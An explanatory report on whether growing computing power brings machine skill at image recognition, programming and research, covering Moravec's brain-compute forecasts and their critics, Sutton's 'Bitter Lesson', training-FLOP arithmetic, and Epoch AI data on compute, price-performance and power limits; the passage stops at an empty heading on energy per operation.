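# Hardware growth and machine skill at image recognition, program writing and original research: the trend and its limits

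## What better hardware is expected to bring, and the terms needed to judge it

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect that as computers get faster and cheaper, machines will get better at skilled mental work such as recognising people and objects in images, writing computer programs, and doing original research. The roboticist Hans Moravec based forecasts on this idea decades ago. The current argument is roughly that developers get more and better chips and use them to train larger systems on more examples, and that these larger systems make fewer mistakes. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, describes the argument in terms of three inputs: computing power, data, and algorithms (the methods that turn the other two into a working system).

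The expectation is really three claims, and any one of them could turn out false while the others hold:

1. The amount of computing that goes into AI will keep growing.
2. More computing lowers error, meaning that a system gets fewer things wrong.
3. Lower error amounts to the skill that people wanted.

Computing, often called compute, means the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. A company can increase it by using faster chips or by buying more chips of the same speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, attributes most of the growth in training computing since 2010 to higher spending, and some to better hardware. The first claim could therefore hold for some years even if chip design stalled. It could also fail while chips were still improving, if investors became unwilling to fund further growth. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director,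 predicted in Henshall's article that at some point more computing would improve performance too little to justify the cost, and that computing would then grow only as fast as chips got cheaper.

The second claim rests on scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to measurements and use to predict error from the amount of computing, model size and the amount of data. It would fail if more computing stopped reducing error, for instance because developers had run out of useful examples. The claim can also seem truer than it is, because developers usually improve their methods and data as they add computing, so error can fall for reasons that have little to do with hardware.

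The third claim is the hardest to test because error is an average over a set of test questions, while skill is the ability to do what a person needs done. If a system for writing programs gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins a 100-step job, it finishes about 37% of such jobs (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). Cutting the error per step to 0.1% raises that figure to about 90%, so a drop of less than one percentage point in error makes an unreliable tool useful. Low error can also overstate skill, since a system might answer every question in a chemistry textbook correctly and never propose an experiment worth running.

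### Networks, parameters and training

Nearly all the systems in question are neural networks, which are long calculations that take in numbers and put out numbers. For a photograph, the input is the brightness values of the pixels, and the output might be a score for each kind of object on a list, with the highest score as the answer. The calculation runs through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by the strength of the connection that carried it, adds up the products, and sends a result to the next layer. The connection strengths are called parameters, or weights, and a large network has billions of them.

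According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first layers of an image network may pick out edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces or objects. The network learns to detect these features during training, without a programmer writing the detectors.

Developers train a network on training data, a large collection of examples. For object recognition, each example could be a photograph paired with the correct name. In the forward pass, the network computes its answer for the photograph. The training software compares this answer with the correct one. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to find whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error. The software then adjusts the parameters a little in the helpful direction and moves on to the next photographs.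 After very many rounds, the parameters should also work on photographs outside the collection, but this must be tested separately.

The systems that write programs and attempt research are mostly language models, which are networks that developers train on text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one is split into several. During training, the model repeatedly assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. Its error is large when it gave the true next token a low probability. Because the text already contains the right answer, nobody has to label it, which makes it practical to train on trillions of tokens. Program code works as well as prose for this training.

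After this stage, which developers call pre-training, the later stage that matters most for programs and research is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic checker, a program that decides whether an answer is right. Bengio and colleagues note that developers use reinforcement learning with automatic checkers for mathematics and for writing code. For example, a developer might have a model write fifty versions of a sorting program, run each version on some test lists, and reward the ones that sort correctly. This method requires a way to check the answers but doesn't require a finished solution in advance.

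People compare finished systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might consist of ten thousand labelled photographs, with the score being the percentage that a system names correctly. Because the tasks stay the same, scores from different years and companies are comparable, at least in principle. However, the tasks may have appeared in the training data, so that a high score partly reflects memorised answers. Most developers do not track or disclose this, according to Bengio and colleagues. Tidy tasks with one right answer also leave out much of what makes real work hard. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the tendency of systems to do better in such tests than in practice. The larger this gap is, the weaker the third claim becomes.

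### Counting operations

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The number of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures speed, which chip makers use to rate their chips. A fast chip running for an hour and a slow chip running for a month can deliver the same number of FLOP. People easily confuse the two measures, partly because the abbreviations look alike and partly because the word "compute", as Bengio and colleagues point out, can also mean a processor's speed or the hardware itself.

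FLOP counts also depend on convention. A neuron's basic step, a multiplication followed by an addition, normally counts as two FLOP. Some measuring software counts it as one, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, so two figures for the same model can differ by a factor of two just because of how the operations were counted. Some authors prefer a larger unit, the petaFLOP-day, which is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second. This is about 1e20 FLOP, where 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros.

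Training computing is what developers use once, to build a model, and inference computing is what they or their customers use each time somebody runs the finished model. Cheaper chips lower the cost of both. A model uses more inference computing per question when it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or when a user asks for a hundred attempts and keeps the best.

### The cost of a training run

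For a typical language model, a short rule gives the training computing:

training computing (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which help companies work out whether their models cross certain thresholds in EU law. The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2 FLOP. Epoch AI explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation because, at each layer, the software has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6.

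Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The numbers are illustrative and describe no particular product.

6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 1e11 × 1e13 = 6e24 FLOP

Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips that each sustain 4e14 FLOP per second, for a total of 4e18 FLOP per second. Dividing 6e24 FLOP by that rate gives 1.5 million seconds, or a little over 17 days. One such chip would need about 475 years.

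In training, a chip runs well below the peak speed on its data sheet. For the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, the European Commission assumes a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second, so the 4e14 in the example is about 40% of the peak. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes on how the organisation fills its database, puts the typical share at 30 to 50% for large training runs across many chips. With H100s, the example takes 23 days at 30% of peak and 14 days at 50%. The rest of the peak speed is lost because memory cannot deliver numbers as fast as the chip can multiply them, and because the chips have to exchange results over a network. A new chip with a much higher peak but the same memory might therefore speed up training only a little.

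If the 10,000 chips sustained twice the speed, the developer could train the same model in under nine days, or keep the 17 days and use 1.2e25 FLOP. The larger total allows twice the tokens, twice the parameters, or about 41% more of each. Doubling the number of old chips would do the same if they worked together as smoothly, but it would roughly double the price. The rule does not determine which split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest error, and developers make different choices. Two unnamed models among the European Commission's examples each took around 1.6e23 FLOP. One had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, while the other had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion. The rule counts every pass through the data, so the second model's total comes from 61 billion tokens run through it 164 times.

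Models known as mixtures of experts are an exception because they use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only those parameters count. Many image networks are also exceptions. They apply the same small set of parameters at every position in the picture, so they perform far more operations than the parameter count suggests, and an estimator has to count connections instead. If a company keeps the size of its model secret, outsiders can still estimate the computation by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of the peak achieved, provided they can find those figures. Epoch AI allows for an error of about a factor of 3 in either direction in its most confident estimates and about a factor of 31 in its speculative ones, which include its estimate for GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023.

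Inference runs only the forward pass, so a trained model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes, or 2e11 FLOP per token for the model in the example. A 500-token answer takes 1e14 FLOP, which one of the chips above can perform in a quarter of a second at the same sustained speed. An answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes at least a hundred times as much computing. Once users have put 30 trillion tokens through the model, inference has used as much computing as training did.

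### How cheaply someone can check an answer

How much better hardware can improve each of the three skills depends more on how much work it takes to check an answer than on any other difference between them. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and so does any method that uses inference computing to make a hundred attempts and keep the best one. If a computer can score an attempt in a second, more chips mean more scored attempts. But when scoring takes three experts a month, more chips mostly add to the attempts waiting to be scored.

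A face match is easy to check when the person's identity is known. Testers with a collection of reliably named photographs can give a system two pictures, ask whether both show the same person, and compare the answer with the record in a fraction of a second. Object recognition can be checked the same way once people have labelled the pictures. In real use, however, a street camera films strangers, and there may be no record to confirm who they are.

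Anyone can check a program by running it. A test suite is a list of inputs and the outputs they should produce, and running it shows within seconds or minutes whether the program passes, without anyone reading the code. The result covers only what was tested, so a program can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or very hard for another programmer to change.

Research is hard to judge because most of it can't be checked by a program. Mathematics is a partial exception. If a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, a proof verifier, which is a program that checks every step, can determine whether the proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. A claim about a drug or a new material needs an experiment, often a second one in another laboratory, and experts may argue for years over what the results mean. Bengio and colleagues observe that even in AI research,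 it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model's performance. They also consider it unclear how far progress will extend to fields where training data are scarcer and performance is hard to assess.

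## The argument that computing power sets the pace of AI

Moravec developed his argument in the 1970s, as a graduate student at Stanford working on computer vision. His laboratory used a PDP-10, a mainframe that ran a little under a million instructions per second. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the human brain had about a million times as much processing power, and he blamed the field's disappointing progress largely on this gap.

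Moravec based one version of the estimate on his work on images. A vision program applies simple operations to a whole picture, such as subtracting the local average brightness from every point. On a picture of a million points, one such operation took the PDP-10 about 160 seconds. Moravec estimated that the human visual system applies about 1,000 of them to each of ten pictures a second, or 10,000 operations a second. This is 1.6 million times the computer's rate. He cut the ratio to about 100,000 for vision, since a program can skip parts of a picture, and arrived at about a million for the whole brain from the number of neurons and how often they can fire.

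Moravec compared AI research to early aviation. Flight is extremely difficult with a weak engine, but a strong one can get even a crude aeroplane off the ground, and its builders can then improve it by experiment. Similarly, AI researchers with slow computers had to look for efficient methods, which might not exist. With fast computers, they could try several inefficient methods and refine whichever worked. In his account, fast hardware therefore helps researchers find out which program to write, as well as run the finished one.

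Moravec's first price forecast was badly off. He expected the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain, or a million PDP-10s. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the 1990 price of 1 MIPS, about the speed of one PDP-10, as $1,000. MIPS stands for million instructions per second, and an instruction is one basic command to a processor, such as adding two numbers. A million dollars in 1990 therefore bought the equivalent of only about a thousand PDP-10s.

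### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

*Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) attributes AI's slow progress to a lack of computing power. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because research groups kept buying cheaper machines, going from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years programs learned to recognise speech and robots drove across the country. Computer chess, whose sponsors had supplied large machines all along, had kept improving while the rest of AI stalled.

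For vision, Moravec matched tasks to the computer speed they needed:

| Computer speed | Vision task |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow a complex grey patch, as cruise missiles did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road, as the Navlab self-driving vehicles did |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional map of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

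The last row is an extrapolation. The programs that found objects in clutter took about an hour at 10 MIPS, and a computer a thousand times faster would finish the same work in 3.6 seconds. The methods also changed as the hardware got faster. At 1 MIPS the best programs were finely tuned by hand, while at 100 MIPS they had so many parameters that learning software set them better than programmers could. Moravec thought faster computers had made learning practical. He may be right, but the ladder doesn't show how well the old methods would have worked on the new machines.

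### From the retina to the whole brain

To find out how much computing human-level performance would take, Moravec needed a piece of the brain whose job resembled something that programs already did. He chose the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the scene. The retina gets through about ten such pictures a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement:

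100 instructions × 1 million detections × 10 pictures per second = 1e9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 1e14 instructions per second

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program executes about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak, because he had no separate measurement of that share and could have defended a tenth or a hundredth just as easily.

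Hans Moravec predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. Getting there from 500 MIPS in 1998 takes a little under 18 doublings. Machines would reach that level in 2016 at the late-1990s pace of one doubling a year, or in 2033 at one doubling every two years. The forecast therefore left room for some slowing.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), by Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and others, Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected to the use of volumes in Moravec's brain estimate. The retina has about 1e8 neurons and the brain 1e11 to 1e12, so by neuron count the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large, which lowers the requirement to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might be too small, but a smaller ratio makes it too large.) Sandberg also counted the signals that pass between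 groups of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and got 10 billion MIPS. His estimates range from one hundredth of Moravec's figure to 100 times that figure.

Moravec replied that volume is the better guide. Evolution can produce one large neuron or two small ones from the same material, using the same energy to run, and a large neuron with thousands of connections might do the work of dozens of small ones. He accepted that the retina could be untypical. Because it has to be thin and transparent, its computing may be packed unusually tightly, or there may have been less room for evolution to improve it than the rest of the brain.

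In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1980s he based his estimate of the brain's computing power on neuron counts, and that switching to brain volume raised it tenfold. His target had grown a hundredfold since the 1970s, and the date he expected machines to reach it had moved from the mid-1980s to about 2030. His case for using volume is reasonable, but nobody had measured how much computing a cubic centimetre of brain does outside the retina. An error of a factor of 100 would shift the date by about seven years if computing power doubled every year, or 13 years if it doubled every two years.

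### McCarthy's doubts about the missing ideas

John McCarthy (1976), a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, replied to the 1976 essay within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*. He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers could do it if somebody programmed them well enough. Still, he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase Moravec was asking for.

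Moravec claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. McCarthy called this false and argued from Moravec's own numbers. If seeing a picture takes 1,000 operations of 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 can fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew how to solve vision by brute force, he should have been able to demonstrate it slowly on a single picture.

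This is a good argument about finished programs, but it is weaker against Moravec's claim that fast computers help people find the right program. A researcher who needs a thousand trial runs at 44 hours each has to wait five years, and training on a large collection of pictures adds to the wait. The neural networks that transformed object recognition in 2012 depended on fast graphics chips and on training methods unavailable in 1976. McCarthy's concession has therefore held up well, but his hope for existing computers has not, since nobody has achieved human-level vision on a 1-MIPS machine.

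In the 1998 commentary, Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, argued that a machine needs the right structure as well as speed. He cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but achieved little. Moravec answered that most AI researchers still underrated scale. He estimated that AI was short of computing power by a factor of a hundred million, while a human brain is only about a thousand times the size of a mouse's. His answer helps explain why slow machines failed, but it gives no reason to expect a fast machine with poor methods to succeed.

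### Would firing researchers speed up progress?

Hanson, an economist, asked whose computer set the pace in Moravec's argument. If it was the typical researcher's, the field could speed up by firing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show that nobody in the field had used a fast machine before 1990.

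Moravec replied that AI researchers had never been able to afford serious supercomputers, and that the unusual machines they did get were disappointing. Several laboratories had a version of the Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that his robot program never ran at more than about 40 MIPS on the machine, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop workstation.

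He then built a small model of the firing proposal. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a standard workstation, which runs at 100 MIPS in year 1. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. Moravec's figures amount to dividing a fixed computing budget of $100 million a year among fewer people:

| Researchers | Computing per researcher | Year the hardware is fast enough | Researcher-years by then |
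|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 workstations | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 workstations | 14 | 140 |

The goal is a million times the starting speed, which takes about 20 doublings. Giving each researcher eight times as much computing saves three doublings, and a hundred times as much saves between six and seven. Spending the saved salaries on more computers would bring the dates forward by up to another year. The last column gives the total labour, which is the number of researchers multiplied by the number of years. Firing 99% of the researchers makes the hardware ready six years sooner but leaves less than a hundredth of the labour. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in 14 years, because many contributions depend on luck and ten people have few chances to be lucky.

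Hanson called this the start of a model but said it still needed a production function, a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. Here the output would be successful trials per year, and the inputs would be the number of researchers and the speed of their computers. Without this formula, nobody can tell whether 140 researcher-years on supercomputers would achieve more than 20,000 on workstations. Hanson added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

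A simple production function makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose that

successful trials per year = R^b × M^a

where R is the number of researchers, M is the computing that each of them has, and the exponents a and b measure how strongly the result depends on each. If the total amount of computing is fixed, M is proportional to 1/R, so the number of trials is proportional to R^(b − a). Firing people then speeds up research if a is larger than b, and slows it down if b is larger. Moravec gave no values for these exponents. He did concede that if somebody suddenly handed a few researchers an enormous amount of computing, other bottlenecks would take over. His claim that computing sets the pace therefore applied to the mix of people and machines that existed in 1998, and it could fail for a different mix.

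Hanson's other objection was about knowledge. Moravec's examples of steady progress were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processor speed limited them. These researchers worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no reason why progress there should follow processor speed. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether progress in acquiring those terabytes might not follow processor speed. Moravec didn't answer directly, but he agreed that bigger systems would need far more data gathering and experimentation, and he hoped a commercial robot industry would do this work.

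The later history of language models partly supports each of them. Training on text made more computing power useful for a problem that had seemed to be about knowledge. But the method relied on text that people had already written, and faster processors do not produce more of it by themselves.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, later made a more general case for computing in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which can use more and more computing are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. During a single research project, the available computing hardly changes, so researchers do best by building their own knowledge into the program. Over a somewhat longer time, computing becomes much cheaper, and methods that can make use of it overtake the hand-built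 ones. He names two such methods, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

Rich Sutton's evidence in "The Bitter Lesson" comes from four fields. In chess, deep search beat programs that drew on human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, where it also helped that programs learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced features that researchers had designed by hand.

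Unlike Moravec, Sutton gives no threshold and no date. He also doesn't claim that computing is enough by itself, since somebody has to find a method that keeps improving as computing grows. This leaves room for the ideas McCarthy thought were missing, but narrows what kind of ideas they should be. The essay's weakness is that Sutton picked his four fields in hindsight. He doesn't count the general methods that received plenty of computing and still failed, and because he sets no time limit, a supporter can always say that a failed method needed a few more years.

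About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. The designers of image networks build in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and he thought that making a network learn this would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the network's structure and assemble and label its training pictures. Even so, one network for self-driving cars misidentified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks attributed the error to the lack of a built-in human ability to recognise a colour under different lighting. He also expected costs to become a serious obstacle, because chips were improving more slowly and a self-driving car's computers already used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain.

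Sutton and Brooks disagree less about image networks than they seem to, since Sutton mentions the same built-in assumption but gives it less weight. Brooks's strongest point is that a network's success reflects human design and labelling as well as chips, and modern estimates of hardware's contribution have to separate it from that human work. His point about cost is a reason to doubt that the trend will continue, but it doesn't undermine Sutton's account of the past.

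Sutton isn't sure that language models are an example of his lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computing but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for such learning, and pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by pursuing the goal of solving problems. Sutton and the people building language models can both appeal to the lesson, so it evidently doesn't settle which of today's methods to back.

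### How the 1998 forecast has turned out

The hardware part of Moravec's forecast was 100 trillion instructions per second for about $1,000. StorageReview's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Review* lists that graphics card at $999, without the rest of the computer. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Full Specs* gives its peak speed as 56 trillion FLOP per second on 32-bit numbers, a common level of precision, so the card seems to get a little over halfway to Moravec's target.

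MIPS and FLOP per second are different units with no fixed conversion between them. Many instructions do no arithmetic on decimal numbers, while a single instruction on a graphics chip can set off many multiplications. The FLOP figure also depends on the precision of the numbers. The RTX 5080 performs only about 0.9 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5080* advertises 1,801 trillion, which matches the figure HMC Tech gives for very coarse 4-bit numbers when the chip can skip many of the zeros. Depending on the format, the card's speed is between 1% and 18 times the figure Moravec named. Given how rough his brain estimate was, it is fair to say that the processing power arrived about when he expected.

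Moravec estimated that a brain holds the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, about 6,000 times the card's 16 gigabytes of memory. A disk can store more, but it delivers data to the chip much more slowly.

The price of computing also fell more slowly than in the late 1990s, a pace that Moravec thought might even increase. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. That is one doubling about every 21 months over roughly nine years, whereas yearly doubling would have given a factor of about 500.

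Moravec was right that developers would train programs on big central computers and copy the results to many smaller ones. But he thought it unlikely that anybody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate a person, and he expected AI researchers to wait for cheaper hardware. Companies chose to spend the money, so the speed of a $1,000 computer is a poor guide to how much computing power the leading AI systems have used.

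Nobody has yet tested whether 100 million MIPS is enough to do everything a person can do. A graphics card with roughly that much computing power sells for $999, but no program makes it a match for a human being. Until one does, the gap could equally be due to a faulty estimate of the brain's computing power or to missing ideas.

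## How fast computing for AI grows and what could slow it

The computing that developers use to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 edition) puts the doubling time at 5.2 months, and Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year. This is slightly faster than the 4.4-fold growth a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2010 across notable AI models of every kind.

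The newest part of the trend is the least certain. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the model with the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. If the trend continued, the largest run by July 2026 used about 2.5e27 FLOP. But nobody seems to have published an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Astra, or for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose developers keep such details private. Outsiders therefore have to judge growth in 2026 mostly by the chips that companies buy and the sites they build.

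### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to chip speed, number of chips and length of training run for the largest models since 2018. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

| Growth per year | Largest training runs since 2018 | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 |
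|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.6× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.6× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | does not apply |
| Total | 4.2× (in FLOP) | 2.5× (in FLOP per second) |

The three factors in the middle column multiply to only 3.6, because Epoch AI doesn't know all three for every model. For models where it knows all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year, close to the measured total. Out of every ten doublings, about four came from more chips, a little over three from longer runs, and a little under three from faster chips. Developers may also have come closer to their chips' peak speed, with a gain of about 10% a year, but Epoch AI has figures for only 22 models.

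Supercomputer performance grew more slowly than the computing used in training runs, and longer runs explain most of the difference. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company-owned machines grew 2.7-fold a year. Multiplying this by 1.53, the yearly growth in run length, gives 4.1-fold yearly growth in the computing used per run.

In 2019 the machine with the most AI chips was Summit, at a US government laboratory, with 27,648. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000. The speed per chip in these machines rose faster than in AI chips generally, which improved 1.38-fold a year for 16-bit numbers, probably because their owners buy the best chips available. The database covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so it may be missing some leading machines.

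### How much of the growth is money

Another way to split the same growth is into what developers spend and what each dollar buys. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. With training computing growing fivefold, the rest must come from somewhere else:

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

This 3.4-fold yearly growth agrees well with the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports. It comes mostly from higher spending, which pays for more chips and longer use of them, so it overlaps with the factors in the table. Over four years, fivefold yearly growth multiplies training computing by 625. Better value per dollar contributes a factor of about 5, and the other factors together contribute a factor of about 127.

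If spending stopped growing and only price-performance improved, a tenfold increase in computing would take

log 10 ÷ log 1.49 ≈ 5.8 years

instead of the 1.4 years it takes at fivefold growth. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate, from 36% to 66% a year, gives a range of 4.5 to 7.5 years. Sevilla's prediction that computing would eventually grow only as fast as chips got cheaper would therefore mean a trend about four times slower than the present one.

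The 49% averages very uneven progress. Value per dollar improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. A trend fitted to three years with one such change could easily be wrong. However, the 37-fold gain from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300 also works out to about 49% a year, over a much longer period. Data from Pilz and colleagues suggest slower progress. In the leading machines they studied, hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year while speed rose 2.5-fold, so performance per dollar improved by about 32% a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take over eight years.

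Prices also depend on profit margins. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, a chip it designed for its own use, has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI bases the TPU's cost on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin. Stronger competition could therefore make computing cheaper for a while without any advance in chips.

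### Shorter numbers

Chips also calculate faster with shorter numbers, as the RTX 5080's ratings showed. An 8-bit number has half as many binary digits as a 16-bit one, so the circuit that multiplies it can be smaller and less data has to move from memory. According to Epoch AI, an H100 performs about 1e15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 2e15 on 8-bit numbers. But shorter numbers cause larger rounding errors, which can disrupt training, so developers have to find out which parts of the calculation tolerate them.

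The gain from using shorter numbers comes on top of the 49%, because Epoch AI's measure of chip performance multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Moving from 16 to 8 bits gives a developer about the same gain as 1.7 years of improvement in price-performance.

Each change of format brings the gain only once, though, and few changes are left. Going from 16 bits to a single bit takes only four halvings, and the RTX 5080 already handles 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI observed in its newsletter that new number formats took three to four years to come into wide use in the past. Shorter numbers may help for several more years, but they can't provide a doubling every 5.2 months.

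### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model released in 2024, for 72 days. If the length of training runs kept growing 1.53-fold a year from there, it would reach a year in a little under four years. Epoch AI thinks developers are unlikely to train a model for longer than a year, because a long run commits them to methods that soon become outdated.

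Faster hardware creates a similar limit. Suppose a developer has to finish on a fixed date and can use only the machine that exists on the day training starts. An earlier start allows more time, but on a slower machine. If the best machine gets 2.7 times faster each year, a run of T years performs

T × 2.7^(−T)

times as many operations as the machine available on the finishing date could perform in a year. This comes to 0.30 for a run of half a year, 0.37 for one year and 0.27 for two years. The best length is 1 ÷ ln 2.7, or almost exactly one year. Improving methods make it shorter still, since waiting then brings better methods as well as better machines. A developer who can add new chips during the run has less reason to wait.

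Epoch AI warns that the computing used to train AI could grow more slowly after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer. If runs had stayed the same length since 2018, computing would have grown about 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, and a tenfold increase would have taken 2.3 years instead of 1.6. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but they would then need more electricity and money sooner.

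### Electric power and grid connections

An H100 uses up to 700 watts. Its share of the servers, network and cooling brings the total to about 1,700 watts, so the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed about 27 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year and that Colossus required about 300 megawatts. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest sites are now approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million US homes. Nearly all of the increase comes from using more chips, since Epoch AI finds that the power used by each chip grows by only a few percent a year.

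The United States generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so even a 9-gigawatt site would use less than 2% of that. The difficulty is getting so much power to one place quickly. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis gives these typical times:

- A gas or solar plant takes under two years to build.
- A new transformer can take up to two years to arrive.
- A new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection.
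- A transmission line takes about ten years.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A company that waits for a new transmission line could therefore have its building ready eight years before the line, which is why some companies generate power on site. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* notes that Colossus relied on mobile generators because the local grid was too weak.

Paying for the power is much easier. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Epoch AI estimated that a developer who paid for its own gas plants with carbon capture, and for the gas, would add about 20% to its hardware costs. That figure would rise to about 40% by 2030, because chips' price-performance improves faster than their energy efficiency, so each dollar of chips needs more power. Companies could afford this, but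 they may have to wait for permits, pipelines and equipment.

### Energy per operation

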